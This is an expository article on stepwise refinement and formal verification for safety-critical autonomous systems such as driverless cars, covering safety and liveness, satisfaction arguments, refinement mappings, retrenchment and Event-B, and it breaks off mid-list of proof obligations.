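# Stepwise refinement from requirements to implementation in safety-critical autonomous systems

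## Requirements, specifications and the two relations between them

Stepwise refinement is a way of building software, and machines that depend on software, as a chain of models. The first model states only what must hold. Each later model adds design detail, and at each step the designers prove that the new model allows nothing that the previous one forbade. The last model is detailed enough to turn into running code. The method is most attractive where a failure can kill people, and researchers now apply it to autonomous systems, whose software makes decisions without human control, such as driverless cars, driverless trains and self-flying aircraft.

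In the late 1960s, Edsger Dijkstra argued that programmers should develop a program together with the argument for its correctness, instead of writing it first and checking it afterwards. Niklaus Wirth named the method in his 1971 paper *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement*. He started with a one-line task, placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and repeatedly split instructions into smaller ones until he had a finished program. Wirth's steps were informal, so readers had to judge for themselves whether each was sound. Ralph-Johan Back defined refinement mathematically in his 1978 PhD thesis, *On the Correctness of Refinement Steps in Program Development*. He treated a specification as a kind of program, possibly one that no computer can run, and a refinement step as a transformation that preserves correctness. Carroll Morgan's textbook *Programming from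 Specifications* later taught rules for turning a specification into code through such steps.

### One car and one mark on the road

A driverless car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) must stop before a marked point. Its brakes guarantee a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². Stopping takes at most 20/4 = 5 seconds, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so the car needs at most 50 m. In general, a car at speed v with guaranteed braking b needs at most v²/(2b) to stop.

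The requirement "the car stops before the marked point" states what should be true in the world. The engineers derive from it a specification, which concerns only what the driving computer does at its boundary with the world. In this case, the computer must command full braking by the time the remaining distance has shrunk to v²/2b. The engineers then design an architecture, perhaps with one component that estimates the distance, another that chooses the speed and a third that works the brakes. Finally, they write the code for each component.

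Even this requirement is vague, because it doesn't specify whether the car may drive on after stopping, as it may at a stop sign but not at a collapsed bridge. We assume the bridge case, so the car must never be past the mark, and we count a stop exactly on the mark as meeting the requirement.

### Behaviours, safety and liveness

To prove anything about such a chain, we need to describe models and properties in the same terms. The usual choice is the behaviour, or trace, which is an infinite sequence of states that the system can go through. If the system halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable behaviours. Alpern and Schneider (1985) used these definitions in *Defining Liveness* to make precise a distinction that Leslie Lamport had drawn informally in 1977.

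A safety property rules out something bad. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every behaviour that violates the property has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The car is never past the mark" is a safety property because once the car is past the mark, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires something good to happen. By their definition, every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "The car eventually stops" is a liveness property because however long the car has been rolling, it might still stop.

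In symbols, with α a finite sequence of states, β and σ infinite ones, and σᵢ the first i states of σ:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

"The car stops within ten seconds" is a safety property, because a car still rolling after ten seconds has clearly violated it. Requirements with deadlines can be mistaken for liveness properties because they require something good to happen.

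Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every behaviour except those in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and L is P, so it remains to show that L is a liveness property. Suppose some finite α had no continuation in L. Then all its continuations would be in P̄ but not in P, and removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the definition of P̄.

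The split matters in practice because safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. The split also matters because safety alone is easy to satisfy. Lamport points out in *Liveness* that an algorithm meant to keep two processes from being in a critical section at the same time succeeds trivially if no process ever enters. Similarly, a car that never leaves the garage never passes the mark, and it also satisfies "eventually comes to a stand", so the requirements should include that the car eventually arrives.

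### Satisfaction and refinement

A model M satisfies a property φ, written M ⊨ φ, when every behaviour of M is in φ. If B(M) is the set of M's behaviours, this means B(M) ⊆ φ.

An early model usually has many behaviours because it is nondeterministic, meaning that several things can happen next from the same state. Some of this nondeterminism is freedom that the designers have left themselves. Suppose the abstract model A of the car contains a single rule. While the remaining distance d is greater than v²/8 (v²/2b with b = 4), the car may accelerate, cruise or brake freely; once d falls to v²/8, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until it stops. The model leaves open whether the car cruises until the last moment and then brakes hard, or slows early.

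A does satisfy "never past the mark", and the invariant is v² ≤ 8d. In the free zone it holds by definition. Under braking, each metre travelled takes exactly 8 off the right-hand side and at least 8 off the left, so the inequality survives. When d reaches zero, v² can be no more than zero, and the car is standing. (The model reacts instantly. A real controller looks at the road at intervals and needs some metres more.)

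Now let the concrete model C be a car that starts to brake 80 m out, at a gentle 2.5 m/s². That is weaker than 4, yet C stays within the rules of A, because 80 m out the car is still in the free zone. From there v² = 5d all the way down, so v²/8 is always less than the remaining distance and the rule about hard braking never comes into force. C has used up freedom that A offered and has done nothing that A forbids. This is refinement, written C ⊑ A. (Many authors write the sign the other way round, with the abstract model on the left.)

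The concrete model usually has variables that the abstract one lacks, such as brake pressure or the state of a software queue. The definition therefore needs a translation r from each concrete behaviour to what an observer would see at the abstract level. Then C ⊑ A means that r(σ) is in B(A) for every σ in B(C).

Refinement is useful because it preserves satisfaction. If C ⊑ A and A ⊨ φ, then C ⊨ φ, with φ read at the abstract level. To prove this, let σ be any behaviour of C. Because C refines A, r(σ) is a behaviour of A. Because A satisfies φ, r(σ) is in φ. Since σ was arbitrary, every behaviour of C satisfies φ.

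So nobody has to prove "never past the mark" again for the gentle car. The same reasoning applies to a chain of refinements of any length, since a refinement of a refinement is a refinement of the original. The proof holds for any property φ, including liveness as well as safety, but it relies on comparing complete, infinite behaviours. Most practical proof rules compare two models one step at a time, and such a proof may cover only safety.

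Defining refinement as inclusion has two odd consequences. First, a model with no behaviours refines every model and satisfies every requirement, so a specification that contradicts itself can pass its proofs even though no one can build it. Second, inclusion does not distinguish the designers' choices from conditions set by the environment. If A allows any grip between "wet" and "dry", a model that keeps only the dry behaviours is formally a refinement, but the designers cannot control the rain, so they have to keep track of which choices are theirs.

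The two relations can also be treated as one, since any property can serve as a very permissive model, and satisfying the property then means refining that model. Spichkova (2014) takes this view in *Refinement-Based Specification*, where S₀ is the formal version of the requirements, Sₙ is the design after n steps, and the design is correct if Sₙ refines S₀. The case study she finds most interesting, a cruise control system specified for Bosch, has 75 components and came to about 17,000 lines of generated code and 38,000 lines of generated theories for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. It is still worth keeping the relations separate, because satisfaction checks a model against one property at a time and can miss a property that nobody listed, while refinement compares a model with its whole predecessor, including any errors in it.

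### The satisfaction argument

So far we have discussed only mathematical objects. The requirement, however, is about a car on a road, and the computer detects the mark only through sensors and affects the car's motion only through actuators. We still need to explain what connects the requirement to the computer.

The standard way to distinguish requirements from specifications comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which separated three kinds of statement. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment. A domain assumption describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. A specification also expresses a wish, but one "intended to be directly implementable and to support satisfaction of the requirements", in wording that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the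 paper. According to Zave, the framework lets engineers say exactly when requirements work is finished, namely when they can show that the specification and the domain assumptions together imply the requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes this as E, S ⊢ R, with E for the environment, and illustrates it with a lift that must stop level with a floor. The computer cannot observe the lift's position; it can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. In this environment, the sensor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and once the motor is off, the lift rises a further 8 inches and halts. So the specification "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on" leaves the lift a quarter of an inch below the floor. Both facts about the environment are needed to show that the specification makes the lift stop there.

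For the car, the argument looks like this:

- Specification: the computer commands full braking at the latest when d = v²/8, and keeps commanding it until the car stands.
- Domain assumption: under full braking the car slows by at least 4 m/s².
- Requirement: the car is never past the mark.

The step from the first two lines to the third uses the invariant v² ≤ 8d. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes natural laws, which always hold, from hypotheses about the conditions of use. The arithmetic that links speed, deceleration and distance is a natural law in this sense. He also lists expectations of people, for instance that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. The figure of 4 m/s² is a hypothesis, and the whole argument depends on it.

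### The icy road

Suppose the road is icy and full braking yields only 1 m/s². The car is at 20 m/s, 50 m from the mark, and the computer commands full braking exactly as specified. Over the next 50 m, v² falls by 2 × 1 × 50 = 100, from 400 to 300. The car crosses the mark at about 17 m/s, since it would have needed 200 m to stop.

Every proof in the chain was correct. The code refined the architecture, the architecture refined the specification, and the specification together with the domain assumption implied the requirement. That implication still held on ice, but the domain assumption was false there, so the proofs did not guarantee that the car would meet the requirement. The car's actual behaviour was a sequence of states that none of the models included, so no theorem about the models applied to it.

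On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. Two people died (Ladkin, 1995, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*). For nine seconds after touchdown the computer-controlled brakes did not work, because the system had not detected that the plane was on the ground. Yet the inquiry found that the braking software had met its specification, according to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, suggests that the designers may have relied on a false domain property, namely that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. The property is false because a plane can aquaplane on a flooded runway, sliding on a film of water while its wheels stand still.

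The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification ("Am I building the product right?") from validation ("Am I building the right product?"). Refinement proofs belong to verification, while whether the road will ever be icy is a matter for validation. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the literature, stresses that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the domain. This is a bigger problem for autonomous systems than for lifts because the designers cannot fully know the environment in advance, a difficulty that *Requirement Specification, Analysis and Verification for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes as its starting point. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2020) describes a "reality gap" between the modelled environment and the real one, and ranks the operating environment as arguably the biggest challenge from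 outside the system.

Engineers can look for false assumptions systematically through obstacle analysis, in which they negate each assumption and ask what could make the negation true. Van Lamsweerde describes the method with a car's automatic handbrake, which is meant to release when the driver wants to start. The computer infers this intention from a rise in engine speed, on the assumption that engine speed rises if and only if the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning also raises engine speed when it switches on, so on a hot day the handbrake would release even though nobody intended to drive.

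Once the engineers have found such a case, they can weaken the assumption, but the driverless car must then brake earlier or approach more slowly, even on dry roads. If they assume a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the same invariant works with 2d in place of 8d. At 20 m/s the car must then start braking 200 m out, or it can keep to 50 m and approach at no more than 10 m/s. An ice detector would let the car be cautious only when it needs to be, but the engineers would then also have to assume that the detector notices ice.

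### One level's specification is the next level's requirement

The boundary between machine and environment can move. Jackson notes that for people who write the core of an operating system, the environment includes the other programs on the same computer. Van Lamsweerde notes that the boundary may also move during a project. The machine may include sensors and actuators early on, and later only the software. Each time the machine shrinks, the specification at the old boundary becomes a requirement that the smaller machine has to satisfy in its own environment.

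| What the engineers are building | Requirement | Domain assumption | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving computer with its sensors | The car is never past the mark | Full braking slows the car by at least 4 m/s² | Command full braking at the latest when the true distance is v²/8 |
| Driving software | Command full braking at the latest when the true distance is v²/8 | The distance reading is within 2 m of the truth | Command full braking at the latest when the reading is v²/8 + 2 m |
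| Braking routine | Command full braking at the latest when the reading is v²/8 + 2 m | The processor executes instructions as its manual describes | The program text |

Each row is a separate satisfaction argument. In the second, the software cannot read the true distance, so the engineers replace it with the sensor reading and add an assumption about how the two relate. At 20 m/s, the braking threshold rises from 50 m to 52 m. If the sensor reads 2 m short, the car brakes 54 m out, which is harmless.

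Together, these arguments show that the last specification implies the first requirement, provided that all the assumptions made along the way hold. By the bottom row, the claim that the car stops in time depends on assumptions about the brakes, the sensor and the processor. A programmer who looks only at that row sees just one of these, so the others are easy to forget. The team that builds the driving computer assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 4 m/s², but for the firm that supplies the brakes, this is a requirement. A contract between components records this kind of agreement.

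### From an English sentence to a formula

A proof needs the specification as a formula, but engineers write requirements in English. Luckcuck cites a survey of industrial projects in which formalising requirements was the most common use of formal methods. One free tool for this is NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Its users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, explains that each FRETish sentence has up to six fields in a set order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. Scope, condition and timing are optional.

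*A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example requirement from aviation. During flight, a warning must sound within 3 seconds of the aircraft entering the hazard zone around another aircraft. In FRETish, the scope is "In flight mode", the condition is a pair of limits on horizontal and vertical distance, the component is "the aircraft", the timing is "within 3 seconds" and the response is "satisfy warning_alert".

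The car's specification comes out as:

`when distance <= braking_distance the car shall until standing satisfy full_brake`

The sentence has no scope, so it applies to the whole journey. FRET turns such a sentence into temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. The past-time version needs three of these operators. Hφ means that φ has held at every moment up to now, Yφ means that φ held at the previous moment, and φ S ψ means that ψ held at some moment and φ has held ever since. In what follows, c denotes the condition, s denotes "standing", b denotes "full_brake", and *first* denotes a formula that is true only at the first moment.

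The translation begins with the trigger, the moment when the condition becomes true or, if it is true from the outset, the first moment:

t = c ∧ (*first* ∨ Y¬c)

The rule for "until" then links the trigger to the response, and the missing scope spreads the result over the whole journey. Conrad and colleagues' rules give, after some simplification:

H( (¬s S (¬s ∧ t)) → b )

At every moment so far, if the car had come within braking distance and had not stood still since, the full brake was on.

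Small changes to the sentence change what it requires. With "immediately" in place of "until standing", the response has to hold only at the trigger itself, so a car that braked for an instant and rolled on would comply. If no timing is given, FRET assumes "eventually", and the car may brake arbitrarily late. The FRETish "until" also doesn't require the car ever to stop; if it never does, the brake just has to stay on. The original sentence is therefore a pure safety property, and the domain assumption is needed to conclude that the car does stop. Jackson counts "cause this event within time t" as liveness, but it is safety by Alpern and Schneider's definition.

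FRETish has 8 options for scope, 2 for the condition and 10 for timing, giving 160 combinations. FRET's developers first checked the translation into logic by testing the formulas against large numbers of generated traces, and caught some subtle errors. Conrad and colleagues then proved, with the theorem prover PVS, that a trace fits the meaning of a FRETish sentence exactly when it satisfies the past-time formula that FRET generates. The proof covers the step from restricted English to logic. For the earlier step, from what the engineer had in mind to the restricted English, FRET offers diagrams and a simulator in which the user can change the signals and see whether the requirement still holds. Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first, but became effective fairly quickly because their requirements fell into recurring patterns.

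Before an analysis tool can check a model or a program against the formula, an engineer has to tell FRET manually which of the model's signals "full_brake" stands for. If the engineer picks the signal that requests braking when the requirement refers to the pressure at the wheels, every later proof will be about the request instead of the pressure.

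## How to prove that one model refines another

Checking the behaviours of a concrete model C one at a time cannot prove that C refines an abstract model A, because behaviours are infinitely long and even a small controller can have infinitely many. If A has internal variables, the proof must also give their values at every moment of every concrete behaviour. Abadi and Lamport (1988) point out in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* that each of these values may depend on the whole concrete behaviour, including its future. The proof is much easier if each value depends only on the concrete state at that moment, because comparing single steps is then enough.

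### From behaviours to steps

To compare steps, we need a relation between the states of the two models. Let R(s, a) mean that the concrete state s corresponds to the abstract state a. R is a forward simulation if it meets three conditions:

- Related states look the same from outside.
- Every initial state of C is related to some initial state of A.
- Whenever R(s, a) holds and C can step from s to s′, A can get from a to some a′ with R(s′, a′), in zero or more steps that make the same visible change.

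Refinement then follows by induction, at least for safety properties. For any behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … of C, the second condition gives an initial abstract state a₀ related to s₀, and the third gives a₁ from a₀, a₂ from a₁, and so on. These abstract states form a run of A that looks the same from outside, so the engineers need to check each kind of step only once, however long the car drives.

A refinement mapping is the simplest case, in which R is a function f that gives each concrete state exactly one abstract state. Abadi and Lamport's definition has four conditions:

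1. f(s) and s have the same visible part.
2. f maps initial states to initial states.
3. If C can step from s to t, then either A can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
4. f maps every complete behaviour of C to one that meets A's supplementary condition, which normally states A's liveness requirements.

The first three conditions concern only states and pairs of states. The fourth concerns whole behaviours, although it can often be checked step by step as well, using a quantity that keeps decreasing.

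The case f(s) = f(t) in the third condition is a stuttering step, in which C does something but nothing changes at the abstract level. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) uses a clock to explain why such steps are needed. A clock that shows hours and minutes takes 59 steps between changes of the hour. If the specification of an hour clock forbade steps that leave the hour unchanged, a clock with a minute display could not refine it. Abstract models should therefore always allow stuttering. A concrete model might then stutter forever, for example by repeatedly reading its sensor without acting. This cannot violate a safety property, but it can violate liveness, and a fairness assumption may be needed to rule it out.

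### The blocked road

Suppose the requirement is that the car never moves while the road is blocked. The abstract model has three states:

- A1: the road is clear and the car is moving.
- A2: the road is clear and the car is standing.
- A3: the road is blocked and the car is standing.

On a clear road the car may start and stop, which takes the model between A1 and A2. An obstacle takes the model from either state to A3, and when the obstacle leaves, the model goes to A2. No state has both a blocked road and a moving car, so the model satisfies the requirement.

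The concrete model adds a sensor reading and a braking phase. It cycles through six states, C1 to C6. To keep the list of states short, we assume that obstacles appear only in front of a moving car and leave only after the car has stopped. The brakes come on in the same step that the sensor reports the obstacle.

| Concrete state | Road | Sensor reading | Car | Abstract state that looks the same |
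|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | clear | clear | driving | A1 |
| C2 | blocked | clear | driving | none |
| C3 | blocked | blocked | braking | none |
| C4 | blocked | blocked | standing | A3 |
| C5 | clear | blocked | standing | A2 |
| C6 | clear | clear | standing | A2 |

The proof works for the second half of the loop. The step from C4 to C5 matches A3 to A2, C5 to C6 is a stuttering step because only the sensor reading changes, and C6 to C1 matches A2 to A1. The proof fails at the step from C1 to C2, in which an obstacle appears. The only path from A1 to a blocked road in the abstract model leads to A3, where the car is stationary, but in C2 the car is still driving.

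Changing the translation can make the proof succeed without establishing the requirement. Suppose we read the abstract "road" as the sensor reading and count a braking car as standing. C1 and C2 then map to A1, C3 to C5 map to A3, and C6 maps to A2, and every step has a match. But this proves only that the car is braking or standing whenever the sensor reports an obstacle, which is not the requirement. Requiring related states to look the same from outside rules out this translation, provided that the engineers count the real road and the real motion as visible.

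The mistake is in the abstract model, which requires the car to stop the instant the road becomes blocked. No car can do this, because sensing and braking take time, so the requirement has to allow for that delay. If the sensor reports an obstacle within 0.5 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s needs at most 5 seconds to brake to a stop, the new requirement could be that the car is stationary within 5.5 seconds of the road becoming blocked and stays stationary until the road is clear.

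The new abstract model has a fourth state, A4, in which the road is blocked and the car is moving. A clock t starts at zero when the obstacle appears, and the car must leave A4 before t exceeds 5.5 seconds. C2 and C3 now both map to A4. The step from C1 to C2 matches A1 to A4, the step from C2 to C3 is stuttering, and the step from C3 to C4 matches A4 to A3.

We also have to show that t stays within its limit, and the step conditions alone don't prove this. They don't rule out a concrete state in which t is already 4 seconds and the car has only just begun to brake, from which t could reach 9 seconds. This state never occurs, but we need an invariant to exclude it from the proof. The invariant is that t is at most 0.5 seconds in C2, and at most 0.5 seconds plus the time spent braking in C3. Lamport and Merz make the general point that the conditions have to hold only for states the concrete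 model can reach. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, observe that people who carry out such proofs almost always begin by proving invariants.

The new requirement is weaker than the old one. In 5.5 seconds the car can travel 0.5 × 20 + 50 = 60 m, so it may hit something that appears 40 m ahead even though every proof is correct. The failed proof was useful because it led to replacing a requirement that no car could meet with a figure that people can discuss. Deciding whether 60 m is acceptable is part of validation.

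### When refinement holds but no mapping exists

A concrete model C can refine an abstract model A even when no function from concrete to abstract states can prove it. This can happen when the abstract model stores information that the concrete model discards. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) describes two models that accept numbers and report the largest so far. The abstract model stores the whole set of inputs, while the concrete model stores only the maximum. Their external behavior is identical, but no function can compute the set from its maximum.

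A history variable solves this problem. It is an extra variable in the concrete model that records past events, here the inputs, and doesn't affect anything else. The mapping then reads the set of inputs from it. The history variable exists only for the proof, so the finished program doesn't have to store it.

History variables do not help when the abstract model makes a choice earlier than the concrete one. Consider a delivery car that leaves its depot, follows a main road and turns left or right at a fork. In the abstract model, the car chooses the turn as it leaves the depot and keeps the choice in a hidden variable called plan. In the concrete model, it chooses only at the fork. An observer sees the same journeys in both cases, so each model refines the other. But the mapping has to give the concrete state "on the main road" one value of plan. If the value is "left", the concrete step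 to the right has no match, and if it is "right", the step to the left has none. (Abadi and Lamport's own example is a system that displays ten values, which one model chooses all in advance and the other chooses one by one.)

According to a later note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, researchers already knew that a mapping might need history variables when Jim Saxe found a simple example in which they were not enough. Abadi and Lamport therefore introduced the prophecy variable, which stores a guess about the future. In the fork example, we add a variable p to the concrete model. When the car leaves the depot, we set p to a guess, either "left" or "right", and the car can then turn only in that direction. Every journey in the original model is still possible with the correct guess, so the visible behaviours stay the same. The mapping sets plan to p, and every step then has a match.

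The same proof is possible without an extra variable if we reason backwards. In a backward simulation, every concrete state is related to at least one abstract state, and initial concrete states are related only to initial abstract states. For each concrete step from s to s′ and each a′ related to s′, there is some a related to s from which A can reach a′ with the same visible change. We can relate "on the main road" to both values of plan. If the car turns right, we look back and pick the abstract state in which the plan was "right". Lynch and Vaandrager proved that a forward simulation amounts to adding a history variable and a backward simulation to adding a prophecy variable, in both cases followed by finding a mapping.

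A variable that guesses the future can exclude behaviours that the model allows. Recording the past does not carry this risk, because every behaviour has a beginning but not necessarily an end. Abadi and Lamport describe a machine that counts 0, 1, 2, … and may stop at any number or never. If a prophecy variable guesses the number at which the machine stops, every guess is finite, so the variable excludes the behaviour that counts for ever and in effect adds a liveness condition. To prevent this, their rules allow only finitely many guesses for each state.

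A mapping may also fail because the abstract model takes more steps than the concrete one. Abadi and Lamport compare two clocks that show hours and minutes and count seconds internally. One counts single seconds and the other counts in tens, so the clock that counts in tens takes too few steps to match the other. Adding what Lamport and Merz call a stuttering variable gives it the missing steps.

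The original prophecy variables proved hard to use in practice. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. Their newer kind of prophecy variable predicts which of several actions will happen next, as p does at the fork, and can make many such predictions in a row.

In *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, Lamport and Merz (2017) use Lamport's specification language to work through a refinement proof for an algorithm that reads a row of memory registers while other processes write to them. The reader copies the registers one by one and repeats this until two successive copies agree. In the abstract model, the whole read happens in an instant. Whether that instant comes before or after a particular write can depend on whether another process writes later, so the mapping between the two models has to depend on future steps.

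### Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem

Can the extra variables always make up for a missing mapping? Abadi and Lamport proved that they can, under three conditions. In their framework, a specification consists of a state machine, which lists the initial states and the allowed steps, and a supplementary condition, usually about liveness. The theorem says that if C refines A, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to C, without changing its visible behaviours, so that a refinement mapping to A exists, provided that:

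- C is machine closed. This means that its supplementary condition rules out no finite run that its state machine allows.
- A has finite invisible nondeterminism. For any finite stretch of visible behaviour, there are only finitely many ways in which the internal state could have developed, not counting stuttering.
- A is internally continuous. If A forbids a complete behaviour, one can tell this from the visible part, which may be infinite, together with some finite portion of the complete behaviour.

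The first condition is needed because the extra variables affect only the state machine. They cannot help if the specification's state machine allows every step and the supplementary condition imposes all the restrictions. The counting machine shows why the second is needed, since an abstract model that stores the stopping number in advance has infinitely many hidden choices. The third is needed for cases such as an abstract model with a hidden flag, set at the start, that is true exactly when the counting will eventually stop. A prophecy variable can guess the flag, but no finite part of a behaviour can show that the guess is wrong.

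Abadi and Lamport proved that suitably written specifications always meet these conditions when A states only a safety property. They left open the case of arbitrary liveness properties.

The theorem's proof also gives little practical help in finding a mapping. Its history variable stores the entire past of the concrete model, and its prophecy variable stores a whole stretch of matching abstract behaviour. The variables in a useful refinement proof have to store far less, and choosing what to keep requires some understanding of the design.

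Later results remove the conditions, but each has a drawback. Lamport and Merz, adapting a proof by Wim Hesselink, show that a mapping always exists if a single constant may predict the complete behaviour, but add that this "defeats the purpose of refinement mappings", because it only moves the reasoning about whole behaviours into the constant. Manolios proves that a mapping always exists in a branching-time framework, which compares the choices open at each state as well as the resulting behaviours. Refinement is stricter in that framework, so the late-choosing delivery car would not refine the early-choosing one, because no abstract state on the main road leaves both turns open.

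### Checking with model checkers and theorem provers

Once the engineers have a relation, they need to check every step. A model checker does this by exploring states, and a theorem prover does it by logical deduction.

| | Model checker | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Models of fixed, finite size, and a property or relation to check | Models whose sizes may stay open, a relation, invariants and often guidance for the proof |
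| Returns | Confirmation, or a run that ends in the failure | A proof that covers every size, or a goal that it could not prove |
| Cannot handle | Models with too many states to explore | Proofs for which nobody has supplied the necessary invariants |

In the blocked-road example, a model checker would return the run from C1 to C2, which would make the problem obvious. A theorem prover would leave an unproved goal such as "if the road is blocked and the car is driving, then the car is standing", and an engineer would have to work out whether the goal is false or the proof lacks an invariant.

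Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, tested a combination of the two approaches on communication protocols that deliver numbered messages over unreliable channels. In the Alternating Bit Protocol, the sender marks each message with a bit and sends the next one only after an acknowledgement shows that the message has arrived. They tried checking this protocol directly in the tool Maude, with message numbers up to 64 and a queue limit of 32, but stopped after an hour without a result.

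They then used a simpler protocol, whose channels hold one message each, as the abstract model. The method has three steps:

1. Model-check the invariant on the simple protocol.
2. Show that, for related states, the simple protocol's invariant implies that of the larger one.
3. Show that the relation is a simulation. For each of the larger protocol's eight rules, Maude applies the rule to a state made of symbols that stand for arbitrary values, and searches the simple protocol for zero or more steps that lead to a related state.

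Each step took less than a second. The relation compares the sender's and receiver's bits, the current message number and the list of received messages, and ignores what is in the channels. Losing or duplicating a message in a channel is therefore a stuttering step, and longer queues do not slow the second and third steps.

Ishibashi and Ogata added another layer for the Sliding Window Protocol, in which the sender can have up to 16 unacknowledged messages. They related it to the Alternating Bit Protocol and reused the earlier result. They report that a previous direct check with another model checker was limited to a window of 4 and one-bit messages.

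The property checked for this protocol is weaker than the paper suggests. It requires the received list to be a subsequence of the sent list. The paper describes this as excluding loss, but a receiver that stored nothing would pass. The relation between this protocol and the Alternating Bit Protocol is more informative, because it requires the received lists in both to be the same, and the Alternating Bit Protocol's invariant allows no gaps. The method covers only invariants so far, and people still have to design the abstract models and find the relations.

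Theorem provers can also work with program code. In *Flexible Refinement Proofs in Separation Logic*, Bílý, Matheja and Müller (2021) copy the abstract model's variables into the program as ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. Every operation with a visible effect must then correspond to a step that the abstract model allows. In their introductory example, two threads take turns printing the even and odd numbers. The automatic verifier Viper checks this example in about 3.8 seconds, but someone must first write the invariants that link each thread's private counter to the abstract one. The method compares finite traces, so it preserves only safety properties.

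Larger proofs often use interactive provers, in which a person guides the deduction. *Stuttering for Free* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2023) used the interactive prover Coq to develop a simulation technique for stuttering, and applied it to simplify part of the theory behind CompCert, a verified compiler for C. Tools for Event-B, a refinement method common in railway projects, automatically generate the step conditions as proof obligations and pass them to provers.

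### Retrenchment

We repaired the blocked-road proof by changing the abstract model. Some researchers think engineers should also have a formal way to describe a step that is not a refinement. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, distinguish between using refinement to build up a specification at a high level and using it to implement that specification at a low level. They argue that refinement has shortcomings in the first use, where an early model is often an idealisation that no real system can match exactly.

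Retrenchment is an alternative to refinement that weakens the condition on steps. In refinement, if R(s, a) holds and C steps from s to s′, then A must be able to reach some a′ with R(s′, a′). Retrenchment adds two predicates. One limits when this condition applies, and the other, called the concession, describes what may hold after the step if R(s′, a′) does not.

For the blocked road, we could keep the original abstract model and pair its step from A1 to A3 with the concrete step from C1 to C2. The concession would formally describe the mismatch, which is that the road is blocked in both models but the car is still moving in the concrete one.

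In an industrial example, the developers of the Mondex electronic purse, a smart card that holds money, proved by hand that its design refined an abstract model with the security properties. *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2005) uses retrenchment to deal with the card's sequence numbers, which are finite in reality.

The main objection to retrenchment is that properties no longer transfer automatically. After a conceded step, R may no longer hold, so the condition doesn't cover the next step and the induction stops. "The car never moves while the road is blocked" is true of the abstract model and false of the concrete one, even though the retrenchment between them is valid. Supporters of retrenchment accept this. Banach and Derrick (2006) write in *Filtering Retrenchments into Refinements* that its flexibility comes with "much feebler guarantees", and Banach and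 Poppleton found in *Sharp Retrenchment, Modulated Refinement and Simulation* that only special cases keep the various simulation properties.

For a safety-critical system, this loss is serious because the conceded cases are likely to be the dangerous ones, and each needs a separate safety argument. Restating the requirement, as we did with the limit of 5.5 seconds, keeps the transfer of properties. Refinement with a numerical tolerance can also keep it where the two models differ only by small amounts. Retrenchment seems more useful early in a project, as a record of where the idealised model differs from the real system.

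Banach and Derrick propose recovering some of the lost guarantees by filtering a retrenchment down to a refinement. In the blocked-road example, any exact refinement of the original model would have to leave out the step from C1 to C2, so it would cover only journeys on which no obstacle appears in front of the moving car.

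## Refining a driverless car's controller in Event-B

Jean-Raymond Abrial developed Event-B from his earlier B method, which engineers have used for driverless trains. Event-B's proof obligations amount to a forward simulation, split into parts small enough to prove one at a time. In 2024, three researchers applied Event-B to a car that must cross traffic and stop at a target while unverified software does much of the driving.

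### Machines, events and proof obligations

An Event-B model consists of contexts and machines. A context contains constants, such as the deceleration that the brakes guarantee, and axioms about them. A machine contains variables, invariants and events. Each event has a guard, which must be true for the event to occur, and an action, which describes how the variables then change. Many events also have parameters, which can take any values that the guard permits.

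When one machine refines another, a gluing invariant links their variables. Mammar, Frappier and colleagues give a simple example in *An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*, which models a European standard for train control. Their early machines record which section of track each train occupies. A later machine divides the sections into subsections, and its gluing invariant requires the subsection at the front of a train to lie in the section that the earlier machines record.

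The tool Rodin generates the proof obligations. In what follows, a stands for the abstract variables, s for the concrete ones and p for the parameters, and a prime marks a value after the event. The abstract event has guard G and action Q, the concrete event has guard H and action K, I is the abstract invariant and J the gluing invariant. Slightly simplified from Hoang's *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, the main obligations are:

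- Invariant preservation: I(a) ∧ G(a, p) ∧ Q(a, p, a′) ⇒ I(a′). If the invariant holds and the event occurs, the invariant still holds afterwards.
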